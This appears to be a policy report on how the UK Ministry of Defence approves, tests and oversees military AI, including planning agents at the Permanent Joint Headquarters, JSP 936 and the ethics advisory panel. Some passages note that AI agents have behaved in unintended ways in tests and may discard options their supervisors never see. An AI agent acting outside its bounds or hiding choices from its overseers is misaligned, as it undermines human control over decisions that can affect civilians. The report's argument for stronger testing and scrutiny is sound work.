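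AI agents are central to the taskforce's work. Knighton said it would begin automating operational planning with "multi agentic solutions", in which several agents work together, at the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which runs British operations overseas. He said headquarters today consist of people enabled by technology, and he wanted "technology enabled by people". The unit with the most freedom from normal controls is therefore introducing agents into work where a planning error could affect a whole operation.

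The taskforce has access to people who could check its work. The Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* (2026) lists Dstl and AISI among its related organisations and describes testing as part of the job. It also says the taskforce will measure success by "operational advantage delivered, not technology demonstrated". This is a sensible warning against impressive demonstrations that never reach a soldier, but the MOD will still need trials to know whether an agent gave planners an advantage or just produced plans sooner.

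### Partnerships abroad

Burnham has also looked to allies for faster progress. Cole and Wilkinson describe an agreement he signed on 24 August 2026 that made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. Britain can use Ukrainian battlefield data to train its military AI, and in return will support Ukraine with research and development. On 22 September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Its aims include helping the two countries' forces work together and protecting critical infrastructure.

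The Ukrainian agreement could help with testing as well as training. Battlefield data shows how equipment looks when it is damaged, camouflaged or half hidden by smoke, which is hard to reproduce on a range in England. The MOD would have to keep some of this data out of training, because a model trained on the test examples will score well without having learned much. British testers would also need data for the High North or the open sea, since a model that recognises vehicles in eastern Ukraine may do badly in snow or on water.

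In a June letter to staff, the Ministry of Defence's leaders said they wanted the US government's help to obtain the most advanced American models, and proposed shared trials with allies. Shared trials would save time and money, but American testers would concentrate on American uses and rules. A British RAISO would still need evidence that the model suits British uses and rules.

In the Defence Investment Plan, the MOD also promised to accelerate its work with Germany on long-range precision weapons and artillery. The safety case and weapon review for each programme would have to cover any AI in the weapons.

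### Paperwork and missing evidence

A project can be late because somebody has not signed a form, or because nobody yet knows whether the system works. The two delays look the same on a timetable, and people who want faster adoption often complain about them together. An exemption can remove the first kind of delay, but in the second case it can only let the team go ahead without knowing whether the system works.

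There is plenty of evidence that paperwork causes delay. In Westminster Brief's *Uncrewed Defence Systems*, the Labour MP Fred Thomas listed some of the regulators that deal with uncrewed systems, including the Civil Aviation Authority, the Military Aviation Authority, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, Ofcom and the Environment Agency. A Conservative MP, Rebecca Smith, complained that a workboat code was preventing autonomous vessels from being licensed to operate in British waters. One industry figure told Sifted that complex bureaucracy and unclear funding were slowing the MOD down. A parliamentary committee has also published a report urging the department to become more comfortable with risk and rapid development.

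These complaints are mostly about licences, contracts and money. In his speech, Knighton blamed recruitment, layers of approval and old computer systems, but gave no example of an AI system that an ethical review had held up. He recalled a delegate at an April conference who had heard speakers call for urgent action four years running. JSP 936 was less than two years old at the time, so it cannot explain most of that delay.

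The MOD began looking for unnecessary rules in February 2026 with its *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence*. The MOD wanted regulation to be "as permissive and simple as possible" while recognising the need for safety. Officials asked companies for examples of unreasonable burdens, barriers to testing and rules that had kept them out of the market, but not for examples of accidents that a rule had prevented. The answers will help the MOD find rules that are too burdensome, but are less likely to show which ones are worth keeping.

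Regulatory "sandboxes", in which developers try out a product under relaxed rules while a regulator monitors them, could reduce both kinds of delay. UK Defence Journal's *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing, MPs told* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard said the Regulating for Growth Bill, then before Parliament, would allow them. A company could fly a drone in realistic conditions before it had met every requirement for normal use, and collect the evidence the regulator needs. This is a better exemption than one that lets a system go straight into service, because it makes the tests happen sooner.

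The MOD has also tried to speed up testing. It developed the Defence AI Centre's AI Model Arena with the British company Advai and a government investment fund. The Arena lets suppliers test their models against military uses on a common platform, and can assess up to 100 models at once. This would help a buyer choose between models that recognise tanks, for example. But an agent that plans an operation needs a longer trial, because its mistakes may appear only after many steps and in combination with other software.

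In the June letter, the MOD's leaders set the more ambitious goal of being able to rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". They promised to "explore" developing a way to do this with AISI. They also aimed to make the most advanced models available as soon as possible at every level of secrecy. The taskforce already has its exemptions, but the rapid tests that would make them safer are still only a goal. CSIS identifies a similar gap in procurement, where recent reforms have made buying faster without necessarily addressing what is different about AI.

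The war in Iran is a warning about what can happen when people have less time to check targets. On 28 February 2026, an American strike on a primary school in Minab killed at least 157 people, most of them children. US staff had reassessed and approved more than a thousand possible targets within days, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited by Drone Wars UK. A wall had separated the school from the neighbouring military site for at least nine years. Some staff had expected Maven, the American AI targeting system, to flag outdated information.

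The Pentagon had not published its own findings by September, so it would be wrong to blame the deaths on speed alone. But people can find a mistake like an old entry in a target list if they have time to look. Knighton cited American planning in the same war as an example of how AI offers an advantage by making it faster to find and strike targets. He later told the Lords committee that the Permanent Joint Headquarters' capacity to manage targets had risen by 900% after defence applied existing tools to data it already held. That means staff can handle ten times as many targets, but the figure would be more reassuring alongside an error rate.

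The same headquarters is due to receive the taskforce's planning agents. If faster contracts save three months, the taskforce could use that time to run the agents alongside human planners in an exercise and compare the results. If it instead delivers the agents three months earlier, their first realistic test may be a live operation.

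## The case for outside scrutiny and binding limits

No outside body could delay the taskforce's planning agents just because they plan badly, and the MOD's critics want to change that. They include academics, charities and campaigners who disagree about whether Britain should have military AI at all but share much of their reasoning. They argue that a department that wants a system should not be its only judge, that secrecy stops outsiders from correcting the department's errors, and that officials can change or waive internal policy without a vote. They also argue that faster use multiplies the harm of each mistake.

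### Why internal checks may not be enough

Under JSP 936, project teams rate their own risks, and most of the people above them also want the system delivered. The MOD can answer that nobody has a stronger interest in equipment that works, because its own people suffer when the equipment fails. That is a good reason to trust its judgement of a radio or a parachute, but a weaker one for a tool that might mistake a school abroad for a barracks, because the victims would be neither soldiers nor British voters and would have few ways to complain.

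The MOD's ties to its contractors complicate oversight further. Progressive International's *The great Ministry of Defence to Palantir pipeline* (2026) quotes Iain Overton of Action on Armed Violence, who is worried about a "steady stream" of senior defence officials moving to Palantir, the American data company. Palantir's UK chief executive also joined the council through which the MOD consults the defence industry, a few months before the department announced a strategic partnership with the firm. Some of the people judging a supplier's software may later work for that supplier, though none of this proves that an official approved a bad system.

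Secrecy makes such judgements hard to check. Drone Wars' *Challenging increased secrecy around Britain's military programmes* describes how the MOD stopped giving the group statistics that it had released for more than a decade. The MOD argued that Britain was now in "a pre-war situation". When the group challenged the decision at a tribunal, it learned that the MOD had told the Information Commissioner that nothing disclosed to Drone Wars had caused harm. Future disclosures might still be dangerous, since an enemy preparing for war will study material that a peacetime rival ignored, but the MOD has withheld the information without an example of past damage. The group also argues that small circles of insiders are prone to groupthink.

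In 2024 the MOD commissioned independent researchers to study civilian harm. According to Ceasefire's *UK MoD review recommends strengthening procedures on civilian harm mitigation and response*, the study found that adequate systems to track and investigate harm to civilians were missing, had fallen into disuse, did not suit modern warfare or could not expand for a larger war. Airwars (2026) reported that the MOD will not publish the full text. In its own summary, the Ministry of Defence (2026) said that British practice "aligns closely with" emerging international standards and in several areas exceeds them, particularly in preventing harm.

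Both accounts could be right, because an army can plan its strikes carefully and still fail to find out whom it killed. The missing records are the critics' best evidence on AI, because without them nobody, including the MOD's own staff, can work out how often a targeting tool is wrong.

They also distrust rules that the MOD can change alone. JSP 936 is not a law, and ministers have already exempted Taskforce RAID from some normal controls. The MOD can also change its practice without changing the text, because its standard for human control of weapons is "context-appropriate human involvement". UNA-UK, a charity that supports the United Nations, objected that this could mean almost anything and that the military was in effect telling the public to "leave it to us". Drone Wars UK called the phrase "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

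The law of armed conflict applies to AI as it does to any other technology, and ministers cannot waive it as easily as the MOD can rewrite its own ethical principles. But the MOD has written little about how that law applies to AI. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, counted almost 50 paragraphs on ethics in the relevant section of JSP 936 and three on law. They found no legal points in the passages on assurance.

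### What speed does to mistakes

Drone Wars UK argues that speed is a risk because, if AI allows an air force to strike 1,000 targets in a day, a 1% failure rate could mean ten incidents a day in which civilians are hurt. The 1% figure is hypothetical, and defenders of AI would say that good software should make fewer mistakes than tired analysts.

That may be true without making civilians safer. Suppose human staff approve 100 strikes a day and get 2% of them wrong, but with AI they approve 1,000 and get 1% wrong. The error rate halves, but the number of mistakes rises from two a day to ten. If the number of strikes rises tenfold, the error rate has to fall by 90% to keep the number of mistakes the same. Knighton told peers of a tenfold rise in the capacity to manage targets, so this case is realistic. However, commanders might not use all of that capacity, and a faster campaign could also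 be shorter.

Human approval may not keep up with AI either. *Human in the loop*, an article from the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), calls human checks vital but warns that they may not scale to AI agents, because people cannot respond quickly enough. UNA-UK reports that all the panellists at a campaign event in Parliament agreed that a person with only seconds to approve a target does not have meaningful control. The political theorist Elke Schwarz warned in Computer Weekly that states may resort to violence more readily when people are less involved in the decision.

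These worries are about AI that helps to find or attack targets. An agent that orders spare parts can also repeat a mistake many times, but the Army can usually return the parts.

### Who is asking for what

Georgia Cole and Isabella Wilkinson hold the views closest to the government's. They accept that AI brings military advantages and see opportunities for Britain to develop it responsibly. They call for mandatory testing and transparency because they think rapid investment without these safeguards could undermine the security it is meant to provide. They also want Britain to help shape international rules.

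Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, mostly criticises the MOD for what it hides or fails to record, including civilian harm. The MOD could answer many of these complaints by publishing a register of the AI systems it uses, their suppliers and any harm to civilians that investigators had confirmed.

Article 36, an organisation named after the treaty article on weapon reviews, concentrates on autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force to them without human intervention once a person has activated them. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, Article 36 (2024) called for a treaty that would ban systems that target people directly and require meaningful human control over other uses of force. Such a treaty would barely affect AI agents that plan, draft or order supplies. Article 36 (2023) made a smaller request of the UK government, asking it to answer specific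 questions about what its standard of human involvement should entail.

Drone Wars UK opposes the adoption of military AI. It doubts that anyone can make such AI "ethical" and wrote after the Minab strike that the rush to deploy AI in warfare "has to be resisted". It is particularly worried about AI agents, because some have behaved in unintended ways in tests and the MOD already plans to deploy them for warfighting. But it makes some demands that a government in favour of AI could meet, such as more disclosure and parliamentary approval for every deployment of armed drones.

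Sari and Evans are concerned about readiness as well as law. Companies have no duty to build products that comply with the law of armed conflict, so the MOD could have to choose between an expensive redesign and a system it may not lawfully use. They want the MOD to work out what the law requires and tell industry early.

Some proposals for regulating AI in general might also cover defence. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates AI regulation in Britain and called for new legislation. Heaton (2026), in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*, adds that the committee wants one independent regulator, established in law, and compares its plan with the European Union's AI Act. But the EU law exempts systems used only for military purposes, so a British law on the same model could place no new check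 on the MOD.

| Who | What they want | Form it could take | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and Wilkinson | Mandatory testing and openness about use | A statute, or a published rule with no private waivers | Parliament, or the Defence Secretary |
| Overton | Less secrecy; records of civilian harm | A published register | The Defence Secretary |
| Article 36 | A ban on systems that target people; duties of human control | A treaty | The Foreign Office to negotiate; Parliament before ratification |
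| Drone Wars UK | A halt to the rush; approval of armed drone deployments | A Commons vote | The government and MPs |
| Sari and Evans | Clear legal requirements for suppliers | Detailed guidance | The MOD |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | A general law on AI | A statute and a regulator | The government to introduce a bill; Parliament to pass it |

An independent panel would be the easiest of these checks to create, since the Defence Secretary could appoint one without legislation, but it would also be easy to ignore. The MOD's ethics panel was advisory and had no formal decision-making powers, as RTAU explained. A new panel would therefore need at least the right to see test results and publish its objections.

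The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists what is missing from the controls on the most capable commercial models, including legal powers of access, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop. The committee was not writing about weapons, but its list would serve well as a first draft of what a military inspector would need. Parliament has considered much less. In November 2021, according to UNA-UK, peers debated an amendment from the former defence secretary Lord Browne that would have required the government to review what AI in weapons meant for the armed forces. The amendment would not have created a power to stop anything.

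### The replies

Outside inspectors could examine secret test results if they had the same clearance as the judges at IPCO, who already examine secret requests for surveillance warrants. This answers the MOD's most obvious objection, that nobody can judge classified systems in public. The objection does rule out publishing full test results, because an enemy would reproduce the conditions in which a target-recognition model fails.

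At the Drone Wars tribunal, an MOD witness accepted that there should be oversight but wanted it "behind closed doors" with selected MPs. Drone Wars called this a backward step. It would be if closed sessions replaced public scrutiny, but they would be an improvement for systems that Parliament is currently told nothing about.

The need for secrecy does not justify withholding everything. Drone Wars UK has published its own list of 26 military AI programmes, although the MOD refused to give it any details of three RAF projects called Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. If a small campaign group can compile such a list, a foreign intelligence service can too. MPs would learn a good deal from an official register with the same sort of information, while Britain's enemies would learn little.

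A second reply is that limits may bind only Britain. The UK government told the UN that there is "no gap" in how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. It went further in its answer to a Lords committee, quoted by Drone Wars UK, saying that a treaty banning such weapons "represents a threat to UK Defence interests". Its position has changed little since. In October 2026 a Foreign Office minister, answering a question in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), spoke of building understanding and of "practical risk-reduction measures" but did not mention a treaty.

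The worry that a treaty would bind Britain but not its opponents is reasonable. Cole and Wilkinson report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, and a state that uses such weapons is unlikely to give them up just because Britain does. Supporters of a treaty respond that it is meant to bind many states at once. Ninety-eight states backed a binding instrument in November 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In a paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for banning only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, and argues that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns. But if Russia stayed out, Britain would still be accepting a limit that its most likely opponent had refused.

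A rule that the Army must test an agent before using it is different, because it takes no weapon away and because British software would be no more reliable if Russia refused to test its own. Testing takes time, and the delay could be serious in a war, so a sensible law would allow ministers to waive a test in an emergency if they recorded the reason and told a committee of MPs.

Finally, ministers can say that they already answer to Parliament. Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026) records that in February 2026 the Conservative MP James Cartlidge asked an urgent question about the MOD's contracts with Palantir, which the defence minister Luke Pollard had to answer in the Commons. No regulator could replace this kind of accountability, but it depended on Cartlidge knowing that the contracts existed. MPs cannot ask about an agent they have never heard of, and Drone Wars says that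 ministers have refused to answer questions about drones on the grounds that the drones are intelligence assets.

### Which demands survive

The case for recording civilian harm holds despite all three replies. The MOD's own study recommended new procedures to track and investigate such harm, and totals for a whole campaign need not reveal how any system works. Secrecy does little to justify having no published procedure. A tribunal that upheld the MOD's refusal to release documents to the monitoring group Airwars still found that the lack of a published procedure could damage public confidence, according to Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’*.

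The guidance that Sari and Evans want would also cost the MOD little, and might save it money. A register would still work in a shortened form that made each system's name, purpose, supplier and responsible official public and gave security-cleared MPs access to the rest.

Testing requirements last if someone outside the project can enforce them. JSP 936 already requires tests, but the MOD decides whether a team may depart from them. An independent inspector with the power to halt a project would provide outside enforcement. To meet the MOD's objections to a regulator, the inspector should have no role in approving systems and should cover only AI that affects the use of force or can act on important networks.

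The case for a treaty is weaker while Britain's main adversaries may refuse to join, but the government could answer Article 36's questions about human involvement without signing one. A Commons vote before every armed drone deployment would be difficult in an emergency and would warn the enemy, so a vote soon afterwards is more practical.

Drone Wars UK's opposition to adoption is the hardest demand to defend, because it would rule out even a tool that spared civilians. But the MOD has not published the error rates or records of civilian harm that would show it has such a tool.

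## Whether the approval chain works in practice

The best public evidence about JSP 936 in use is *Laying the Groundwork*, an eleven-page report that the MOD wrote about itself and published in October 2025. It summarises the annual statements of the department's RAISOs, and is good evidence that the department filled the posts and collected the statements. It contains no example of an AI system that was refused, changed or withdrawn as a result.

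### What the senior officers reported

The post was originally called "AI Ethics Senior Accountable Officer", but the word "accountable" was later removed. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024), the minutes of a May 2024 meeting, records that defence organisations were then nominating these officers, with the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency among the furthest ahead.

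By October 2025, 17 organisations had nominated a RAISO. They include the Army, Navy and RAF, as well as the Oil and Pipeline Agency and Sheffield Forgemasters, a steelmaker owned by the MOD. A minority said they were not yet using AI. The list of organisations does not name two of the most important parts of the reformed department, Knighton's Military Strategic Headquarters and the National Armaments Director's group. Another organisation's RAISO may cover Taskforce RAID, which reports to Knighton, but an outsider could not tell which from the list.

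The statements covered strategy, training, risk management and relations with suppliers. Most organisations said that AI featured in their strategies, and the Ministry of Defence judged that most had a strong understanding of where they used it. Several had updated their internal policies because of JSP 936. Over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, so up to eight had not.

The biggest challenge across all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people, and the Commons Defence Committee has also examined this skills gap. Without such people, an organisation cannot easily tell a good product from a bad one, and the MOD admitted that some of its organisations lacked the maturity to be "intelligent customers".

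RAISOs were also short of help. Some relied on technical experts who helped them on top of their own main jobs. This had worked well for a few projects, but the statements included a case for dedicated teams, especially in the larger organisations. The MOD liked the idea of having less senior Responsible AI Officers in military units, who would report AI incidents and pass problems up to the RAISO. It compared these officers to the people who run safety programmes.

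The MOD was least specific about complex and high-risk systems. It said that turning its general policy into practical guidance for particular uses "remains an ongoing task", and that people working on sensitive projects needed timely expert advice. It has since made some progress. According to Burges Salmon, the Defence AI Centre's 2026 handbook gives teams evidence requirements, templates and routes for referring problems to a RAISO. Teams using the templates still need someone who can judge whether the evidence they collect, such as evidence about an agent's mistakes, is good enough.

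These admissions are hard to reconcile with the MOD's conclusion in October 2025 that governance matches the level of AI activity. If every organisation is short of people who understand AI, governance can match activity only while there is little AI to govern. Activity has grown since then. In June 2026 the MOD's leaders urged all staff to use AI, and Taskforce RAID began work. The 2025 conclusion is therefore a poor guide to the position at the end of 2026.

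A second edition would help, but the MOD does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. RAISOs must produce a statement every year, so a second set ought to exist. The first edition ends with a promise to implement "these recommendations", but the published text has no list of them, so nobody outside the MOD can check how many it has carried out.

### What a RAISO's signature is worth

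The Ministry of Defence calls the role of RAISOs "strategic and facilitative". A RAISO who signs the annual statement vouches for the organisation's arrangements, such as its training and its routes for raising concerns. RAISOs do not test or certify AI systems, and they are not responsible for "system-level assurance", which means showing that a particular system is fit for its use.

This division of labour is sensible, because one senior officer could not test every AI system in the Army. But it limits what the statements can prove. If the Army's supply agent started ordering the wrong parts, the Army's RAISO could still truthfully report that the project had a risk assessment, a trained team and a named owner.

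Confidence in any system therefore depends on the project team and its senior responsible owner. If they misjudge a risk, the RAISO has no test results of their own to check the team's opinion against.

Ministers' answers to Parliament have the same weakness. In *Defence Equipment and Support*, Pollard (2025) told MPs that the purchasing agency uses commercial cloud tools to develop software and AI, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service where appropriate. He said all such use is assured through Secure by Design, the MOD's approach to building in security from the start, and "in line with MOD policy on AI". He did not say what the assurance process found.

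The Ministry of Defence's minutes of the ethics panel's May 2024 meeting record a warning that risk assessments should not become "a mere tick-box exercise". They also record the points that responsible AI "is not free" and that the MOD would have to budget for training and technical assurance. A year and a half later, the RAISOs' main complaint was still the shortage of skilled people.

### Where the directive is hard to apply

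*AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a June 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, is a structured review of the requirements in Part 1 of the directive JSP 936. It groups the practical difficulties into eight areas, including whether the evidence and argument for a system are adequate, how to manage that evidence, how people and AI interact, and ethics. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, Cockburn and Farrow conclude that JSP 936 is a sound foundation, but that the MOD needs better methods, more guidance and stronger organisations to make it work.

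Cockburn and Farrow worked from the text and did not follow projects through approval, so their paper shows where teams are likely to struggle, but not how many have. Its findings do match what the RAISOs said from experience about missing guidance and expertise.

Agents make some of these difficulties much worse, and judging whether evidence is adequate is probably the hardest of them. JSP 936 sets no scale of dependability and leaves risk owners to judge whether the evidence is good enough (AGORA, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, 2024). *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists assumptions behind normal testing that may not hold for agents, including that testers can specify everything a system might do and that it will behave the same way when they repeat a test.

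If an agent completes 100 independent trials without a serious failure, the team can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3%. At a 3% failure rate, an agent that placed 100 orders a day would get about three badly wrong each day. The calculation also assumes that the trials resembled real use, which is difficult to guarantee when the agent can choose its own steps. JSP 936 does not specify how many trials the risk owner should treat as enough.

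The evidence is also harder to manage, because somebody has to work out which test results still hold whenever the supplier updates the model or the Army connects the agent to a new database. JSP 936 requires teams to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate". CSIS warns that a system can do well in tests and then fail six months into operational use, so an annual check could easily be too slow.

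AI agents make human interaction difficult in a different way, because an agent may discard options that its supervisor would have preferred but never sees. A team that claims human oversight as a control needs to show what the human could see and how long they had to look at it.

Ethics may be the area that agents change least. For both a missile and a planning tool, whether a harm is acceptable depends mainly on what the MOD uses the system for. Agents do complicate the earlier step of identifying everyone affected, because a team cannot list them all in advance if the agent can choose how to reach its goal.

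### Nobody has published a full list

It is difficult to judge an approval process without knowing how many systems should have gone through it. The MOD has given several totals since 2019, but they count different things.

| Date | Figure | What it covers | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 140 | AI activities across defence, leaving out some back-office projects | An internal data collection exercise |
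| 2022 | Over 200 | All AI-related programmes | An estimate by officials |
| March 2024 | Over 250 | Research and development projects | Monitoring by the Defence AI Centre |
| April 2025 | Over 400 | AI-related projects and programmes | A minister's written answer |

The first two figures come from a freedom of information case. In August 2022 a requester named Burt asked for the titles of the "over 200" programmes that the MOD had mentioned in its AI strategy. The MOD took five months to reply and said it did not keep "a single central list" (Ministry of Defence, 2023). That figure reflected officials' understanding of what was under way at the time. They could offer only the 2019 list, with parts removed to protect security and relations with allies.

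A little over 70 titles remained, about half the original total. The projects listed include an autonomous submarine, predictive maintenance for Chinook helicopters, a "Pers Admin Virtual Agent" and a project called "Antibiotics, Antibodies & Autophagy". Two projects are called Minerva, with a note to warn readers that the name is duplicated.

The figure of 400 goes back at least to April 2025, when Coaker (2025), then a defence minister, told the House of Lords in *Defence* that the MOD had "over 400 AI-related projects and programmes". techUK's later figure of 400 or more initiatives probably comes from this answer or the same internal source. Coaker did not explain how officials reached the number, so we cannot safely conclude that military AI nearly tripled in six years. Some of the increase may come from better counting or a broader definition.

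The Ministry of Defence (MOD) gave two reasons for having no central list: AI could appear almost anywhere, and defence organisations run much of their own business. The first is a fair point about old technology, since a register need not include every radar that filters out birds. In an answer about the position in March 2024, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the MOD said it could not give accurate statistics on the share of its capabilities that used AI, because some forms had been in widespread use for decades. The second reason reflects a deliberate choice, as the MOD's AI strategy had said there was "no single overall owner for AI in Defence".

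But JSP 936 has since made a shorter list possible. Every project it covers must have an ethical risk assessment, so the MOD could build a register by collecting the first page of each one. The component organisations are already developing ways to track their own AI, according to the RAISO report. There is no public sign that anyone has combined these efforts.

The rest of government offers only a partial substitute. In February 2026, an MP asked whether there was a register of AI systems across government. Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, replied by pointing to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which departments publish a record of each algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about people. Departments may leave out tools on national security grounds, which could exempt a planning agent at a military headquarters.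 An agent that orders spare parts might fall outside the standard altogether because it makes no decisions about people.

### Checking by the person at the desk

The lack of central tracking that Thomas reported on 13 November 2026 applies only to the use of AI in the MOD's policy documents, where individual staff do the checking. AI in weapons goes through a different process, so his answer is not evidence that nobody tracks it. The answer does show how the MOD treats AI that it regards as low risk, and policy documents matter because they include the rules that everyone else in defence has to follow.

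The MOD labels some of its documents to disclose the use of AI, as JSP 936 requires. A note at the end of the RAISO report says that humans wrote it, used AI tools for spell checks and summarisation, and reviewed the results. A central record of such labels would let the department find every document that had relied on a faulty model.

One official can check a date or a quotation in a few minutes, but summaries of large collections are harder to verify, and the MOD has used AI for those too. In October 2024 Luke Pollard said that AI was helping to analyse more than 8,000 responses, totalling over 2.2 million words, to the Strategic Defence Review, according to Army Technology's *UK MoD using AI to help prepare defence review outcome* (2024). He called the technology an enabler and "not a replacement for human judgment".

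Reading that much would take one person about 150 hours, so a small team could have checked the software's work against a large sample of the originals. Outsiders had little chance to make that comparison. Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed* reports that the review's secretariat refused to identify the program because naming it would probably harm strategy development and operational capability.

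*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, shows why a quick read may not be enough. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions to the prime minister into 21 policy topics. They compared eight ways of setting up the task, checked the results against human labels, and repeated an identical run five times. Leaving out questions on which there was disagreement raised the reported accuracy. How the researchers extracted the model's scores changed the share of answers the system flagged for human review.

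That experiment was not about defence, but its lesson applies there too. Staff who read one set of results cannot see what a different set-up would have produced. A project team that justifies a low risk rating by promising human review of doubtful cases may also be relying on a setting that nobody has examined.

### The record that would settle it

In the argument inside the MOD over the approval chain, Knighton did not name any AI system that an ethical review had delayed, and the chain's defenders have not published an example of a review stopping one.

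The lack of published refusals may have an innocent explanation. JSP 936 was less than a year old when the RAISOs reported. Teams may drop or repair a bad idea before anyone formally refuses it, which would be a sign of success, and the most interesting refusals may be secret. But teams may also give most projects a low rating, and local managers may then approve them without much thought. The published evidence fits all these explanations equally well. The main effect on projects that the Ministry of Defence reports is that JSP 936 helped teams to proceed "with greater confidence", which is welcome only if the confidence is justified.

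The MOD could answer most of these questions with a page of annual totals:

- the number of projects at each of the five risk ratings, with agents counted separately
- the number that approvers refused, sent back or approved with conditions
- the number of times a team departed from a mandatory requirement
- the number of systems that came out of use, even briefly, after behaving outside their limits
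- the average time that approval took at each level.

None of these would tell an enemy how a system works. If only two or three projects had a critical rating, the MOD could group them with those rated severe. The timings would also be useful to Knighton, because they would show whether delays come from ethical approval or from contracts and recruitment.

The conditions that approvers attach to projects would be better evidence of whether the chain works than the number of projects they refuse, since many refusals might mean only that teams were starting hopeless projects. If approvers had reviewed 40 projects with major risks and required real changes to ten, the MOD would have strong evidence that its process has an effect. If none of more than 400 projects had been rated above moderate risk, the ratings themselves would be suspect, because the MOD is buying armed drones and targeting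 software.

Totals cannot show whether an individual rating was right. To test that, the MOD could pick 30 approved projects at random each year, have a second team reassess them without seeing the original ratings, and publish how often the two teams agreed. If the second team regularly gave agents a higher rating, the most likely reason would be that the first team had trusted the person who was supposed to be checking the agents too much.

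## Whether anyone independent scrutinises military AI

Britain has no outside body responsible for checking whether MOD project teams rate their risks consistently. A second team of MOD staff could check this, but the result would be more convincing from an outside body. Between 2021 and 2025 the MOD took advice from an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which its own officials chaired. Parliament and the National Audit Office (NAO) are independent of the MOD, but they look at military AI only occasionally, and Parliament depends heavily on the MOD for information.

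### The AI Ethics Advisory Panel, 2021 to 2025

The Ministry of Defence (MOD)'s AI Ethics Advisory Panel first met on 1 March 2021, chaired by Sir Stephen Lovegrove, then the MOD's permanent secretary. The ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) list officials, senior officers, academics and business people, including an executive from BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 was also a member, so the MOD did not choose only supporters.

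The Ministry of Defence (MOD) kept control of the panel's work. Its terms of reference allowed the panel to advise but not decide anything, and people joined by invitation only. The permanent secretary convened the meetings, ruled on members' conflicts of interest and took the advice to ministers. The DAU supplied the briefing papers and kept the minutes. Outside members could talk about military AI in general, but could not reveal what the panel had discussed unless the MOD had already published it.

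The panel was a reasonable way to get private advice, and the MOD used some of it. Members helped shape the five ethical principles of 2022. In September 2023 they used a report by the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to look at how three research projects had applied those principles. One lesson recorded in the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023) was that teams might need help balancing the principles against military necessity.

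In October 2021, according to Drone Wars UK, the panel considered whether the MOD should have an independent board to carry out AI assurance. Three years later, JSP 936 instead left that work to project teams and made the RAISOs responsible for ensuring it was done. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford ethicist on the panel, told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that members had so far only received drafts and given feedback. Taddeo called the panel "a step in the right direction" but hoped for other boards with "a stick", able to veto or review operations.

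Drone Wars UK obtained the papers of the panel's first five meetings under freedom of information law. It concluded that senior officials were losing interest, because they had passed the chair to subordinates and let the timetable slip. The complaint about the chair has since weakened, as Paul Lincoln, the Second Permanent Secretary, chaired at least three of the next five meetings. The complaint about the timetable still holds, because the panel met 11 times in 57 months, when quarterly meetings would have given it about 20.

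Lincoln's role as chair created a different problem. He told the Lords committee that he was responsible to ministers for implementing the defence AI strategy, according to a UK Parliament transcript. JSP 936 later made the holder of his post responsible for approving severe and critical risks. The same official was therefore responsible for bringing AI into use, approving its riskiest uses and hearing from the people most likely to object.

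### Two warnings about agents

In February 2025 the panel devoted most of its tenth meeting to AI agents. Steven Meers of Dstl thought they could improve command and control, logistics and routine office work. He also raised the risks of false output, of people losing their skills and of delegating too much. Nick Colosimo of BAE Systems warned that "unbounded agency would create unbounded risk".

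Colosimo said engineers could control physical systems such as drone swarms by adapting existing methods, for example independent safeguards, checks while the software runs and limits set by the operator. According to the Ministry of Defence (MOD)'s minutes, this might be more difficult in cyberspace. Sixteen months later, the MOD announced Project Strong, which is partly meant for operations in cyberspace.

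Members added that every extra agent creates more points where a system can fail, and that people would need training to disagree with an agent. Lincoln asked whether the MOD's AI policy would have to change, and if so when. The minutes do not record an answer, and Lincoln left the department the following month.

The panel did not meet again for almost ten months. In that time the government published the Strategic Defence Review and reorganised the MOD, so the panel could only comment on both afterwards. Tim Dafforn, the chief scientific adviser, stood in as chair for the meeting of 3 December 2025.

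The members did not want to slow the MOD down. According to the Ministry of Defence's minutes, they suggested that a new policy should cover the ethical risks of *not* using AI, and argued that clear ethical boundaries help people to decide faster. Their other requests included:

- a place for agentic AI and cyber security on the policy's list of risks
- practical ways for a person to disagree with a machine
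- case studies that explain who makes decisions, beyond the RAISOs
- more ambition from the MOD in shaping the law on military AI
- more frequent meetings of the panel.

The DAU agreed to draw up a schedule of future meetings, but this one was the panel's last.

### A successor that had not met

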